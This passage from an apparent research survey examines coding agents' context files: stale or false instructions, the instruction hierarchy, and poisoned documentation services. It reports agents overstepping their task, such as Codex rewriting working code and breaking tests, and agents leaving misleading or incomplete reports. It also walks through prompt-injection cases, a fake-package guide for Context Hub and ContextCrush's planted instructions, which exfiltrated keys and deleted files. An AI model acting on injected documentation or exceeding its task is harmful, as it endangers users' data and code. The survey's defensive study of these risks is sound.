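An /init command writes a context file without checking whether it helps. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) describes a method in which a model revises the file based on where it falls short. The starting file combines a summary of the repository's structure with general advice. The model invents ten bug-fixing tasks, drafts a solution to each, judges the drafts and proposes edits to the file. This repeats up to five times, and the file can't exceed 3,000 characters.

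On 500 established tasks, each run four times, a small Qwen model solved 25.5% without a file, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the tuned one. The tuned file's lead over each alternative is significant (p < 0.001). The tuned file mainly helped the agent produce a patch that the tests could run on, in 56.2% of tasks compared with 41.7% without a file, but these patches were no more likely to be correct than the testable patches produced without a file.

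The benefit didn't transfer to another model. Nvidia's Nemotron solved 28.4% of the tasks without a file but only 13.2% with the files tuned for Qwen, because it often described what it would do without running any commands.

A tuned file can also improve results while containing false statements. The tuning loop doesn't run code. One line added for Django, a web framework, cites a test in `django/core/tests/test_checks.py`, and the paper presents this line as an example of the specific knowledge that tuning adds. But Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level folder, so the path looks invented. Success on the Django tasks still rose from 27.7% without a file to 35.3% with the tuned one.

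In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) tuned skill files on tasks made by undoing merged pull requests in three Kotlin software projects and having Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 redo them. The six tuning runs cost about $2,000. On 69 tasks set aside for the final test, the agent solved 43 with an empty file, 51 with files from one tuning method and 44 with files from another, but neither gain is significant.

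In their first setup, each task used the repository as it was when someone wrote the original pull request. The tuning program therefore worked from code spanning many months, and wrote files describing folder layouts and interfaces that no longer existed. Agents followed this advice and failed. One file included an instruction to work out which of two kinds of repository the agent was in, when there was only one repository at different dates. Taking every task from a single version of the code largely solved the problem, but the researchers warn that their score "does not certify that the document is accurate".

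### What happens when the file is wrong

Unlike Xu and Wu's work on files that contradict the code, none of these experiments compared a true and a false version of the same file. Gloaguen and colleagues generated each file from the code the agent was about to edit, so it had no time to go out of date, and they didn't report how many of its statements were wrong. The files' average effect near zero could mean that they made little difference, or that correct lines helped with some tasks while wrong lines hurt with others. Dhuri planned to test an agent-written file and a stale rule, but ran neither test.

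*Reversa* (2026), which introduces a tool for documenting old software, cites an experiment by Macke and Doyle that varied the accuracy of documentation. In it, incorrect documentation could harm a model's understanding of code, but missing documentation didn't necessarily. If coding agents respond the same way, a maintainer who can't check a generated file may do better to delete it.

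## Which source agents follow when the file and the code conflict

Deleting a wrong context file only helps if agents would otherwise follow it. Suppose a project's CLAUDE.md contains the line "Use print() for progress messages", but every module now uses logging. An agent that opens a few modules sees both conventions and has to pick one for the code it adds. Xu and Wu tested which convention agents follow.

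### 40 projects with a wrong context file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, a context file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as two ways of storing money or signalling an error. The existing code always used one convention, and the context file required the other. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, so a model's general preference for one convention couldn't decide the result. For example, some context files required `print` where the code used logging, and others required the reverse.

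Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four attempts used the unchanged project, and the other two added a sentence that gave the existing code precedence.

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%.

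Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. One reply listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code rather than the file needed correcting.

Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu then restored the original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex had replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain text constants, so the original tests could no longer import `Column`.

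Deliberately changing a convention often means changing the tests too, so these failures don't prove the programs had stopped working. But the request was only for a new feature, and any other code that relied on `Column` would have failed in the same way. All of Claude Code's runs passed the tests, so tests can easily miss new code that follows the wrong convention.

Xu and Wu created the context files for the experiment and didn't compare human-written files with machine-written ones. Agent software loads a file the same way regardless of who wrote it, so agents would probably treat a mistaken line from an /init command the same way too.

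### One added sentence

The extra sentence went into the user-level context file, which applies to all of a developer's projects. The sentence tells the agent to follow the existing code's conventions when the documentation and code conflict, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

With this sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% overall. Claude Code's share had been 7.5% and reached 94.4%, while Codex's had been only 0.8% and reached 88.3%. Neither agent rewrote existing code, every run passed the tests, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Claude Code had already been reporting conflicts while following the file, so asking for a report probably wouldn't have been enough to make the agents follow the code.

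### How the file might get its advantage

Xu and Wu trace the result to three features of coding agents, each of which is reasonable on its own.

One is that context files often phrase descriptions of the code as commands, as in the `print` example.

Another factor is that agent software gives the context file to the model as an instruction. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message right after the system prompt, introduced by a statement that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex also puts AGENTS.md in a user message and labels it as instructions, but without the emphatic introduction. Codex followed the file slightly more often than Claude Code did, so the emphasis doesn't seem necessary.

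The code instead reaches the model as tool output. The model sees a line like `logger.info(...)` only after it calls a tool to open the file that contains it.

Finally, the instruction hierarchy ranks tool output below user messages. On this explanation, the outdated line in the file ranks as an instruction, while the current code ranks lowest because the agent reads it as tool output.

### Why tool output ranks last

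The ranking protects users against prompt injection. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, give the example of an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains a greeting from Bob and then a command to forward every email in the inbox to Bob's address. A model that treats all text alike may obey the command. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to such messages as if it had never seen the command.

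Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's newer order, which runs from system messages through developer and user messages to tool output. They define it as a set of allowed responses that shrinks at each step. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

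Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A lower-ranked instruction therefore applies only when the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. Suppose CLAUDE.md requires `print` for all messages, and a comment in a source file says to use only logging. The model can't do both, so it should ignore the comment.

But `logger.info(...)` shows what the project does without commanding the agent to do anything, so there is no set C to compare. Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a ranking of instructions, not evidence. An agent in Xu and Wu's projects could follow the file simply because it contained the only instruction on the subject. The ranking could explain the result only if training models to ignore commands in tool output also made them give less weight to facts there. That is possible, but Xu and Wu didn't test it.

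OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, also distinguishes instructions from information. Tool output has no authority by default, but users can implicitly give it some. When a user requests a feature, for example, the model should normally follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. A model may also disregard an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. When it is unsure about an instruction in tool output, it may have to make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty" in its answer. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, rarely did anything like this in Xu and Wu's experiment, but that model is newer than this version of the document and its training may have followed different guidance.

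### Other explanations

The extra sentence reversed the outcome, as Xu and Wu's explanation predicts. However, it was a direct instruction to follow the code, and a capable model would probably obey it whatever its earlier reason for following the file. Models might follow the file because they trust a plain statement more than their own inference from code. They might also assume that the file describes what the team wants next, which is sensible when nothing shows that the file is older than the code.

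In a test from *CodeCrash* (2025), GPT-4o had to predict the output of a function with false comments, one of which stated that the function always returned an empty dictionary. GPT-4o worked through the code and reached the correct result, but then accepted the false comment. The code and comments were part of the same text, so neither outranked the other. This is a single case with an old model, but it shows that a model can follow a false description that has no advantage in rank.

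*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which Xu and Wu also cite, placed conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's input. Across nine older models, rules in project files tied for first with rules in system prompts and user requests, ahead of those in tool and skill descriptions. A tool description explains how to use a tool and isn't the tool's output, so the experiment didn't test files against code. The tie also fits poorly with a strict hierarchy, in which system prompts should override user requests. The experiment used only four pairs of conflicting rules.

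A better test would keep the outdated line the same and change only how it reaches the model. Gemini CLI and Hermes already allow this because they deliver context files from subfolders through tool output, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven systems' source code. Researchers could put the same line in the main context file for some runs and in a subfolder's file for others. If rank matters, agents should follow the line less often when it comes from the subfolder.

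### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had already found that agents follow a written rule over contradictory code. They wrote a STYLE.md file with ten rules on matters such as rounding money and formatting log messages. The existing code broke either four or all ten of them. In 39 trials with two agent programs, the agents followed the file on every decision where it conflicted with the code.

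The agents followed the file even when the existing code used a better practice than the file required. For example, they divided money using floating-point numbers, which can't represent most cent amounts exactly, although the existing code used whole cents. Unlike Codex in Xu and Wu's experiment, they never edited the existing code to remove the contradiction.

Mohammadi and colleagues then compared a correct standard, no standard and a conflicting standard. They ran ten trials of twelve tasks in each condition and used a script to count how often the agent chose the option they considered better.

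| What the agent had | Decisions | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard, only code that used the better option | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse option | 1,195 | 0% |

The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. This holds when all the file's contested rules are wrong, but most real files probably contain both right and wrong rules. Suppose a fraction *q* of a file's rules is wrong and the percentages in the table apply to each rule. An agent would then choose the better option in 1 − *q* of decisions with the file and 0.33 of them without it, so keeping the file would be better until about 67% of its rules were wrong. This estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't, but it suggests that a maintainer who can identify the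 wrong line should fix or delete it and keep the rest.

Agents also don't reliably copy good practice from code. All the existing code used the better option, but without a written rule the agents chose it only 33% of the time.

These results complicate Xu and Wu's explanation. STYLE.md was an ordinary file in the workspace, so it reached the model as tool output, just like the code. Message type alone therefore can't explain why agents favored it. But the tasks told agents to reread the file, which may have given it some of the request's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents preferred the standard because of its authority, its prose form or the reading order.

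### Wrong documentation and missing documentation

The earlier experiment on wrong and missing documentation that *Reversa* cites comes from *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding* (Macke and Doyle, 2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote tests for 164 short functions that worked correctly, so a test passed only if the model had predicted the function's behavior. Without comments, 78.5% of GPT-4's tests passed. Correct comments made no significant difference, but a comment from an unrelated function lowered the rate to 68.1%. Unrelated comments lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 44.7% to 22.1%.

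Both models are old, and a comment about an unrelated function isn't a typical documentation error. A newer model might easily detect and ignore such a comment but still accept the claim that the refund function "rounds to the nearest cent".

The finding that correct comments don't help may depend on how much those comments explain. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) tested documentation designed to describe a function accurately and completely. A model predicted the function's output 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately with this documentation than with documentation written by humans or produced by another method.

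### When the file is right

Xu and Wu's sentence works well when the file is out of date, the only situation their experiment covered. The 91.4% measures agreement with the code, not quality. For each kind of choice, the code used one option in some cases and the other option in others, so it must sometimes have used the worse one.

Suppose the mug shop's CLAUDE.md contains the instruction "Round refunds to the nearest cent", which is what the owner wants, but `refund_cents` still drops fractions. The owner then asks for a second function to refund gift cards. The agent would probably round correctly without Xu and Wu's sentence, but with it would probably copy the existing arithmetic, and customers could lose a cent on both kinds of refund. The sentence would also make the agent report the conflict, but that helps only if the owner reads the report.

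A planned migration has the same problem. The Go project described earlier banned `encoding/json` from business code that still imported it. An agent that follows the existing code would add another import. Ghimire and Damian found that far more dependency rules were violated from the start than went stale later, which suggests that this situation is common for such rules. Other kinds of instruction may go stale more often.

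The consequences can be worse for a security rule. Suppose the file forbids joining customer input to a database command, but older code does this:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

A customer can type a quotation mark and some database code instead of an email address, and may be able to read other people's orders. The safe version passes the address separately:

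```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

An agent that copies the older line adds the same vulnerability to a new feature, and tests with ordinary email addresses will still pass. The agent might decide that a security rule isn't a "convention" and follow the file anyway, but Xu and Wu's results don't show whether it would.

### What a better rule would have to distinguish

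Xu and Wu suggest that makers of agent software put the same precedence rule in the system prompt, so that every user gets it. This would help with stale lines, but it would also affect every project in the middle of a migration.

They also suggest training models to distinguish rules from descriptions. A model should follow "Run the tests before you commit", but it can check "We use print for progress messages" against the code. This would help in many cases, but it wouldn't settle the conflict over `encoding/json`. The ban is clearly a rule, and the old imports alone don't show whether the team still wants to enforce it.

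An agent can often learn from Git whether the code ever matched the line, unless the file and the code arrived in the same commit. If the modules used `print` when someone wrote the line and switched to logging later, the line is probably stale. If the code never matched the line, the team may be working toward it, or a model may have invented the rule. To tell which, the agent would need to know where the rule came from.

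A good rule would also treat new code differently from existing code. All the test failures in Xu and Wu's experiment came from runs in which Codex rewrote working modules. An instruction to leave existing code alone unless the request requires a change might have prevented them, even without a rule on whether the file or the code takes precedence.

The harm a mistake could do also matters, since a wrong choice about money or passwords can do real damage, while a wrong choice between `print` and logging is a nuisance. Claude Code may already take this into account to some extent, because it followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration. Xu and Wu don't explain why, but one possibility is that mixing two ways of storing money would have broken the new feature.

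Developers often want agents to learn from both sources. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) examined rules that users at a large company had written for their agents, some of which required following documented standards and others inferring the right patterns from existing code. Always favoring the code could also worsen the opposite problem, in which agents ignore written rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites evidence that agents' pull requests still need substantial revision because they don't follow project conventions. In Huang and colleagues' main test, 12 newer models complied with 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules.

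A more careful instruction might read: "If the code once matched the documentation and later changed, follow the code. If it never matched, write new code as the documentation requires. Don't rewrite existing code unless the task requires it, and don't copy insecure code. Report every conflict, and ask before making a choice that would be hard to undo." Nobody has tested this version, and it requires the agent to examine the project's history and judge the risks. It also assumes someone is available to answer, so the agent would still need a default in unattended runs like Xu and Wu's.

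## What agents do after a stale instruction fails

An agent that follows an outdated coding convention gets no error message, but one that follows an outdated path should, because the folder no longer exists. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do next.

### Three real stale lines

The researchers searched GitHub for instruction files containing a path that was correct until the code was moved. The line containing the path also had to be an instruction to the agent, and the project had to be active and have working tests. Three lines qualified. The projects' maintainers wrote all three, but a path written by a model would fail in the same way after the code was moved.

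One line is a test command in the AGENTS.md of pyflow, a framework for analysing Python programs without running them. The command, `pytest tests/ifds`, worked until 14 July 2026, when the tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. Another line gives the former location of a piece of code in Cog, the model-packaging tool that added a DeepWiki badge to its README. The third is from the instructions for adding an agent to aghub, a Rust project, and puts the new code in a folder that has since moved to a separate package. After the moves, the pyflow file went through 2 more edits, the Cog file 13 and the aghub file 4, but none of them changed the stale lines.

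Mehtiyev and colleagues planted 22 small bugs in the three projects, each of which made some of the project's own tests fail. They then gave Claude Code only a bug report, plus the instruction files it loads automatically. Half of the reports included the faulty function's name, and the other half described only the general area of the problem. For each bug, the researchers left the stale line in place in some runs, corrected it in others and deleted it in the rest. Two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, attempted every combination five to seven times, for 732 runs in total.

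### A test run with no tests

In one of the pyflow tasks, the bug was a reversed condition. Sonnet used three tool calls to find the faulty code, open the file and correct the condition. It made the same three calls in all three versions of the project, and only its checks of the fix differed.

With the stale line, Sonnet's fourth call ran the documented command in roughly this form:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
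```

The vertical bar, called a pipe, passes the output of pytest, the testing program, to `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. This is a sensible way to shorten long test output, but `tests/ifds` no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests. Sonnet needed a fifth and a sixth call to test the fix. With the corrected line, it needed one check and made four calls in total. With the line deleted, it needed two checks and made five calls.

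The fourth call also looked like a success to Claude Code. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit status, and zero means success. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, pytest returns zero only if it found tests and they all passed, 4 if the command was wrong, and 5 if it found no tests. But GNU's *Pipelines*, part of the manual for the Bash command line, explains that a series of piped commands normally returns the status of the last one. The last command here was `tail`, which printed its few lines and returned zero. Bash's `pipefail` option would have made the series return pytest's error status instead.

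In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale test command, at least one call to the old folder ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't mark any of these calls as an error. Sonnet could see from the output that the folder was missing. But in 16 of the 38 runs in which Haiku used the old path, its command discarded error messages.

In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix tested nothing. This never happened with the corrected command. Sonnet evidently noticed, because it went on to run real tests in all 40 runs. A less careful agent could have stopped at the apparent success and reported that the fix was tested, a claim much like those in the unfaithful work reports described earlier.

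### When the stale line mattered

The table shows how many runs used the old path (by running, reading or writing something there) and how many fixed the bug.

| | Test command (pyflow) | Code location (Cog) | Procedure (aghub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used old path, stale line | 78 of 80 | 0 of 84 | 55 of 80 |
| Used old path, corrected line | 0 of 80 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 80 |
| Used old path, line deleted | 1 of 80 | 0 of 84 | 20 of 80 |
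| Fixed bug, stale line | 79 of 80 | 84 of 84 | 79 of 80 |
| Fixed bug, corrected line | 79 of 80 | 84 of 84 | 77 of 80 |
| Fixed bug, line deleted | 79 of 80 | 84 of 84 | 79 of 80 |

Agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the stale lines had no detectable effect on whether they did. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced the same patch, character for character, in all 15 of its runs, so comparing the finished code would not have shown which of those runs had the stale line.

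Whether an agent used the old path depended mainly on whether its task led there. Every pyflow task ended with running tests, so nearly every run reached the test command. In aghub, it depended on how specific the bug report was. When the report was vague, such as "some agent descriptor behavior is wrong", the agent had to find the descriptor code itself, and the procedure seemed to give its location. Haiku went to the old folder in 20 of 20 of these runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report included the function's name, Haiku could search for it and went to the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still went there in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave the correct current location.

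The Cog bugs were in the same package as the misplaced code, but agents could fix them without looking at that code. The researchers chose these bugs to test whether a stale line distracts an agent working nearby, and it didn't. The 0 of 84 result therefore doesn't mean that outdated code locations are harmless. The study also can't show that test commands are generally riskier than procedures, because each kind of line comes from one project with its own tasks.

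The agents rarely explained why they had gone to the old path. They mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of the 133 runs that used it. A maintainer reading the log of any other run would see an agent looking in a folder that didn't exist and might reasonably blame the model for inventing it.

### Two extra calls

The extra work was clearest for Sonnet in pyflow, where the model used 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. These figures are the median calls for each task, averaged over the eight tasks. Runs with the stale command took longer in seven of the eight tasks.

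Mehtiyev and colleagues call this result exploratory. They made many comparisons of effort, and with enough comparisons some differences will appear by chance. The 95% interval for this difference excludes zero, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku averaged fewer calls with the stale command (16.0 compared with 18.2), but its runs varied too much to conclude much from this difference. In aghub, both models made about two more calls with the stale line when the bug report was vague, and almost no more when it included the function's name. Those figures are also exploratory.

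Two calls are a minor nuisance in one session, but the file loads in every session. If the difference for Sonnet is real and 1,000 sessions reach the line, the total is

2 × 1,000 = 2,000 extra calls

Sonnet also used about 43,000 more tokens per run with the stale command. Over the 1,000 sessions, that would be 43 million tokens, although the difference wasn't statistically significant and the count includes stored text that the model reuses with little computation. At the rate of 19 in 40, about 475 of the sessions would first check their fix with a run that tested nothing.

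An agent that has just found the new folder would need perhaps two calls to correct the path in AGENTS.md, a one-line change. The edit would save at least that many calls the next time a session reached the line. A person would still have to review the edit, but only once.

The figure of 1,000 sessions is an assumption, because Mehtiyev and colleagues measured how many extra calls an agent makes when it reaches a stale line, not how often ordinary work leads to one. If only a tenth of sessions reached the test command, the total would be 200 extra calls, still far more than the correction takes.

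### Recovery without repair

The agents almost always recovered. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, they later ran tests elsewhere or found the current folder, usually by searching the repository. Recovery took a median of two calls.

The agents were much worse at passing the information on. Only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the mismatch, and none suggested correcting the instruction. Across all 732 runs, no agent edited an instruction file. The next session would therefore start with the same wrong line, and its agent would have to find the same folder again.

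Whether Sonnet mentioned the missing folder in pyflow seems to have depended on when it encountered the stale command. If the bug report included the function's name, Sonnet usually encountered the command while checking its fix, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of 20 final reports. If the bug report was vague, Sonnet encountered the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of 20 final reports. By the end of those runs, the missing folder may have seemed like a detail from the investigation. But the type of bug report varied with the task, so another difference between the tasks could explain the result.

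Nobody had asked the agents to maintain the documentation, so leaving it alone is defensible. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md in its final report, often adding that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. Many maintainers would prefer this to an agent that makes unrequested changes, as Codex did when it rewrote working modules to match a stale convention. But mentioning the bad path in the final report would carry little risk. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that agents mention it and propose the one-line correction, but they didn't test this.

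Agents edit these files in real projects. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 33,097 agent pull requests from the AIDev collection and found that 692 changed an AGENTS.md file and 362 a CLAUDE.md file. These counts don't show how many of the edits corrected a stale line. An edit can leave a stale line in place, and the three in this experiment remained through a total of 19 later edits.

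Agents may be especially unlikely to notice stale documentation while fixing bugs. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that 23.2% of agents' merged bug-fix pull requests also changed a documentation file, compared with 44.8% of those that added features. Part of this gap is expected because many bug fixes need no new documentation, but agents fixing bugs still usually leave the documentation unchanged.

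This may help explain why the stale paths in Ghimire and Damian's data were mostly either corrected at once or left for a long time. Whoever moves a folder knows that the old path is wrong. Later agents know only that a command failed, and once they have worked around it, they have no reason to think about the file. In this experiment, the failures were visible mostly to the agent, and the maintainer received a correct fix, usually with no mention of the problem.

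### Correcting a line and deleting it

A maintainer who learns about a stale line can correct or delete it. Deleting it is easier because it doesn't require finding out where the code went. Deletion also prevented most visits to the old path, but in 20 of the 80 aghub runs without the line, agents guessed that the descriptor code was in the old folder. They had only a vague bug report to go on, and the project's layout made that folder a natural guess. No agent given the corrected line made this mistake.

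Deleting the pyflow command didn't reduce Sonnet's calls either. The average stayed at 7.8 because Sonnet needed about as many calls to find its own way to run the tests as to get past the bad command. In the example above, 1,000 sessions would therefore still make the 2,000 extra calls, although almost none would try the missing folder.

This differs a little from Mohammadi and colleagues' result for conventions, where deleting a wrong standard was much better than keeping it. An agent has to work out how to run the tests even if the documentation doesn't tell it, so deleting a wrong test command still leaves it with that work. Correcting the line was the best option in both experiments.

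### Mistakes that cause no error

The stale instruction did little harm in this experiment because the old folders were gone. Sonnet could see that `tests/ifds` was missing, and it found the new location by searching. If the move had left an old copy of the tests behind, the stale command would have run that copy, the tests would probably have passed, and Sonnet would have had little reason to look further.

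The aghub tasks also didn't test the case where that stale line could do the most damage. The line describes how to add an agent, but every task was a bug fix, so the agents used it only as a clue to where existing code was. An agent that followed the procedure might recreate the old folder and put the new file in it. Creating a file doesn't normally fail just because the location is out of date, so the mistake might not show until somebody noticed that the new component didn't work.

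A false statement about behavior can be harder still to notice. Suppose an agent is adding a monthly summary to the mug shop's accounts and reads that `refund_cents` rounds to the nearest cent. It calculates refunds of 667 cents for the summary while customers receive 666. Both programs run normally, so the agent has nothing to recover from. It may even finish sooner, because it trusts the docstring and doesn't open the function. Measured in extra tool calls, the false statement costs

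0 × 1,000 = 0

over 1,000 sessions, and the accounts are still wrong.

Vasilopoulos's outdated combat specification caused a mistake of this kind, and so did the false comment that GPT-4o accepted in the *CodeCrash* example.

The experiment also had reliable tests. The researchers planted each bug in working code, and the original tests could show whether a fix was right no matter what the instruction file contained. The mug shop lacks this protection if an agent wrote its tests from the same code or docstring.

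## Poisoned entries in documentation services for agents

Most of the false statements described so far were honest mistakes. People can also plant false statements to mislead agents, and a service that supplies documentation to agents is an obvious place to do so.

### Why agents fetch documentation

A model learns how to use software libraries and web services from code written before its training ended, and there is usually more old code than new. In his letter *Context for Coding Agents*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says he asked Claude Opus 4.6 for code to call an OpenAI model, and the code used an older interface even though the one OpenAI recommends had been out for a year. Ng had been writing guides for agents with help from AI and web search. To save other developers from having to do the same, he and Rohit Prsad built Context Hub, a public collection of guides that agents can search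 and fetch.

Context7, a similar service run by the company Upstash, gathers documentation from projects' repositories and websites, cuts it into snippets and has models write a description of each one (Upstash, *Inside Context7's Quality Stack*, 2025). Its server had more than 8 million downloads by early 2026.

Both services therefore mix human and machine writing. Context Hub grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in a week, according to Ng's next letter, *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*. Volunteers contributed some of them, and the team was building an AI researcher to help write more. It isn't clear how many were drafted by a model.

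### From contributor to model

Anyone can submit a document to Context Hub as a pull request, according to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*. A maintainer decides whether to merge it. The standard search uses BM25, according to daily.dev's *How to Use Context Hub (chub) to Build a Companion Relevance Engine*. BM25 scores a document by how well its words match the query, giving rare words more weight, so a false guide to Stripe payments can match the query "stripe payments" as well as a true one.

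The agent fetches the document with a command or through an MCP server. An MCP server's reply goes straight into the text the model reads. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on malicious skill files, describes such a reply as "data to the protocol but instructions to the LLM".

Context7 gives the agent more help in choosing a source by providing a benchmark score and a reputation rating for each one. Models produce the score by asking common questions about the library and marking the answers. The rating is based on the age of the source owner's account, followers, contributors and GitHub stars. Upstash illustrates why it added the rating with the official documentation for Next.js, a framework for building websites, and a copy under a personal account. Both had a benchmark score of 82.2, and the copy had a few more snippets, but the official source was rated "High" and the copy "Low".

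### The Context Hub test

In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested what agents do with a false guide from Context Hub and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. Shmueli develops LAP, a competing service that generates documentation from official specifications, and discloses this in the post.

Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe, which handles payments. Each guide presented a nonexistent package as a normal part of the setup and included an instruction for the agent to record it in the project's CLAUDE.md as a requirement. Shmueli never created the packages or submitted either guide to the public registry, so the maintainers never received one. Context Hub's own software served the guides to the agents from a local disk. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply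 chain attacks* mentions the approval of a pull request as the step that completes the attack, which could give the mistaken impression that maintainers had approved a false guide.

Claude Code attempted each task 40 times with each of three models.

| | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: added the false package to the project | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Plaid: warned about it | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
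| Plaid: added it to CLAUDE.md | 35 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Stripe: added the false package to the project | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Stripe: warned about it | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Stripe: added it to CLAUDE.md | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

Haiku, the smallest model, always used the package and never warned the user. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package and added it in the same run. Opus, the largest, never put it in the code or the list of dependencies, but with the Stripe guide it wrote the requirement into CLAUDE.md in 15 runs. Raising Opus's effort setting didn't clearly prevent this. It edited the file in 1 of 10 runs at the lowest setting and 4 of 10 at the highest.

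Those 15 runs matter because copying the line into CLAUDE.md turns tool output into a project instruction for the next session, with no sign that it came from a stranger's document. LAP lists this spread to later sessions as "proven", but a script reset the project before every run, so no later session read an altered file. Shmueli's experiment therefore didn't test whether an agent in a later session would follow the line, though Xu and Wu's results suggest that it might well do so.

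The instructions also made the attack easier, because they told the agent to look up documentation in Context Hub and follow its setup steps. An agent that added the package was therefore following instructions. The post doesn't give the models' version numbers, but they date from March 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has released several more models since.

For a false package to end up on a developer's machine this way, four things have to happen:

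P(harm) = P(published) × P(retrieved) × P(followed) × P(installed)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. Shmueli measured only the third. Nobody installed anything, and retrieval was practically certain because the prompts asked for those guides.

The first probability is the hardest to judge. Shmueli found that maintainers merged documentation within hours while security fixes waited without review, and the post states that no stage of the process checks content. Shmueli was more careful in SC Media, reporting no sign of automated scanning but adding, "I can't say for certain what happens internally". The post states that Context Hub had no security policy, but the Ecosyste.ms record of 20 March, the first day of the audit, lists a SECURITY.md file. A reviewer might have merged the Stripe guide without checking it closely, or might have asked why it needed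 an unknown package.

### Notes that agents leave

Context Hub also lets an agent attach a note to a document. According to its *Feedback and Annotations*, notes stay on the developer's own machine and appear below the document whenever an agent there fetches it again. Only ratings, such as "outdated" or "inaccurate", go to the maintainers. Shmueli describes notes as a way for agents to annotate documents for other agents, but that isn't how they work so far.

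Ng wants to let agents share what they discover, though this is "not yet implemented", according to the launch letter. A separate program, Chub, already lets a team keep its documentation context in the project's repository, so every developer's agent gets the same material.

Even without an attacker, an agent's private note can mislead its later sessions. Suppose an agent is connecting the mug shop to a payment service. Its first refund request times out because the test server is briefly down, and its second succeeds. It saves the note "Refund requests fail the first time; always send two." In the next session, the agent fetches the payment guide, finds the note underneath and writes code that sends every refund request twice. The code appears to work, which seems to confirm the note, but some customers may receive two refunds.

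The note includes a date and the label "Agent note", but not the error message or the number of attempts behind it. Each document can have only one note, so a new note replaces the old one, and a wrong guess can erase a correct warning. At present the damage is limited to one machine. If agents shared their notes, a note based on one timeout could affect everyone who uses that guide. Sharing might also help, because other agents could report that one request is enough, but only if they tried sending just one.

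### ContextCrush

Context7 let library owners add instructions to help AI assistants interpret the documentation. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Noma reported that Context7 passed these instructions on exactly as submitted. They called the flaw ContextCrush.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the instructions arrived through the same server as the documentation, and agents had no reliable way to tell the two apart. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, so an attacker didn't have to break into anything. In Noma's demonstration, an assistant received planted instructions when it made a routine documentation request. It then sent the contents of files that hold passwords and keys to an outside repository and deleted local files. The agent did this damage itself, whereas the Context Hub test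 relied on a developer installing something later.

Two months earlier, Upstash had described a model that scanned every code snippet for prompt injection before Context7 stored it. The owners' instructions also reached the agent, but evidently they were not scanned.

Noma disclosed the flaw to Upstash on 18 February. Upstash began work the next day and released a fix on 23 February that cleans the instructions and adds other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

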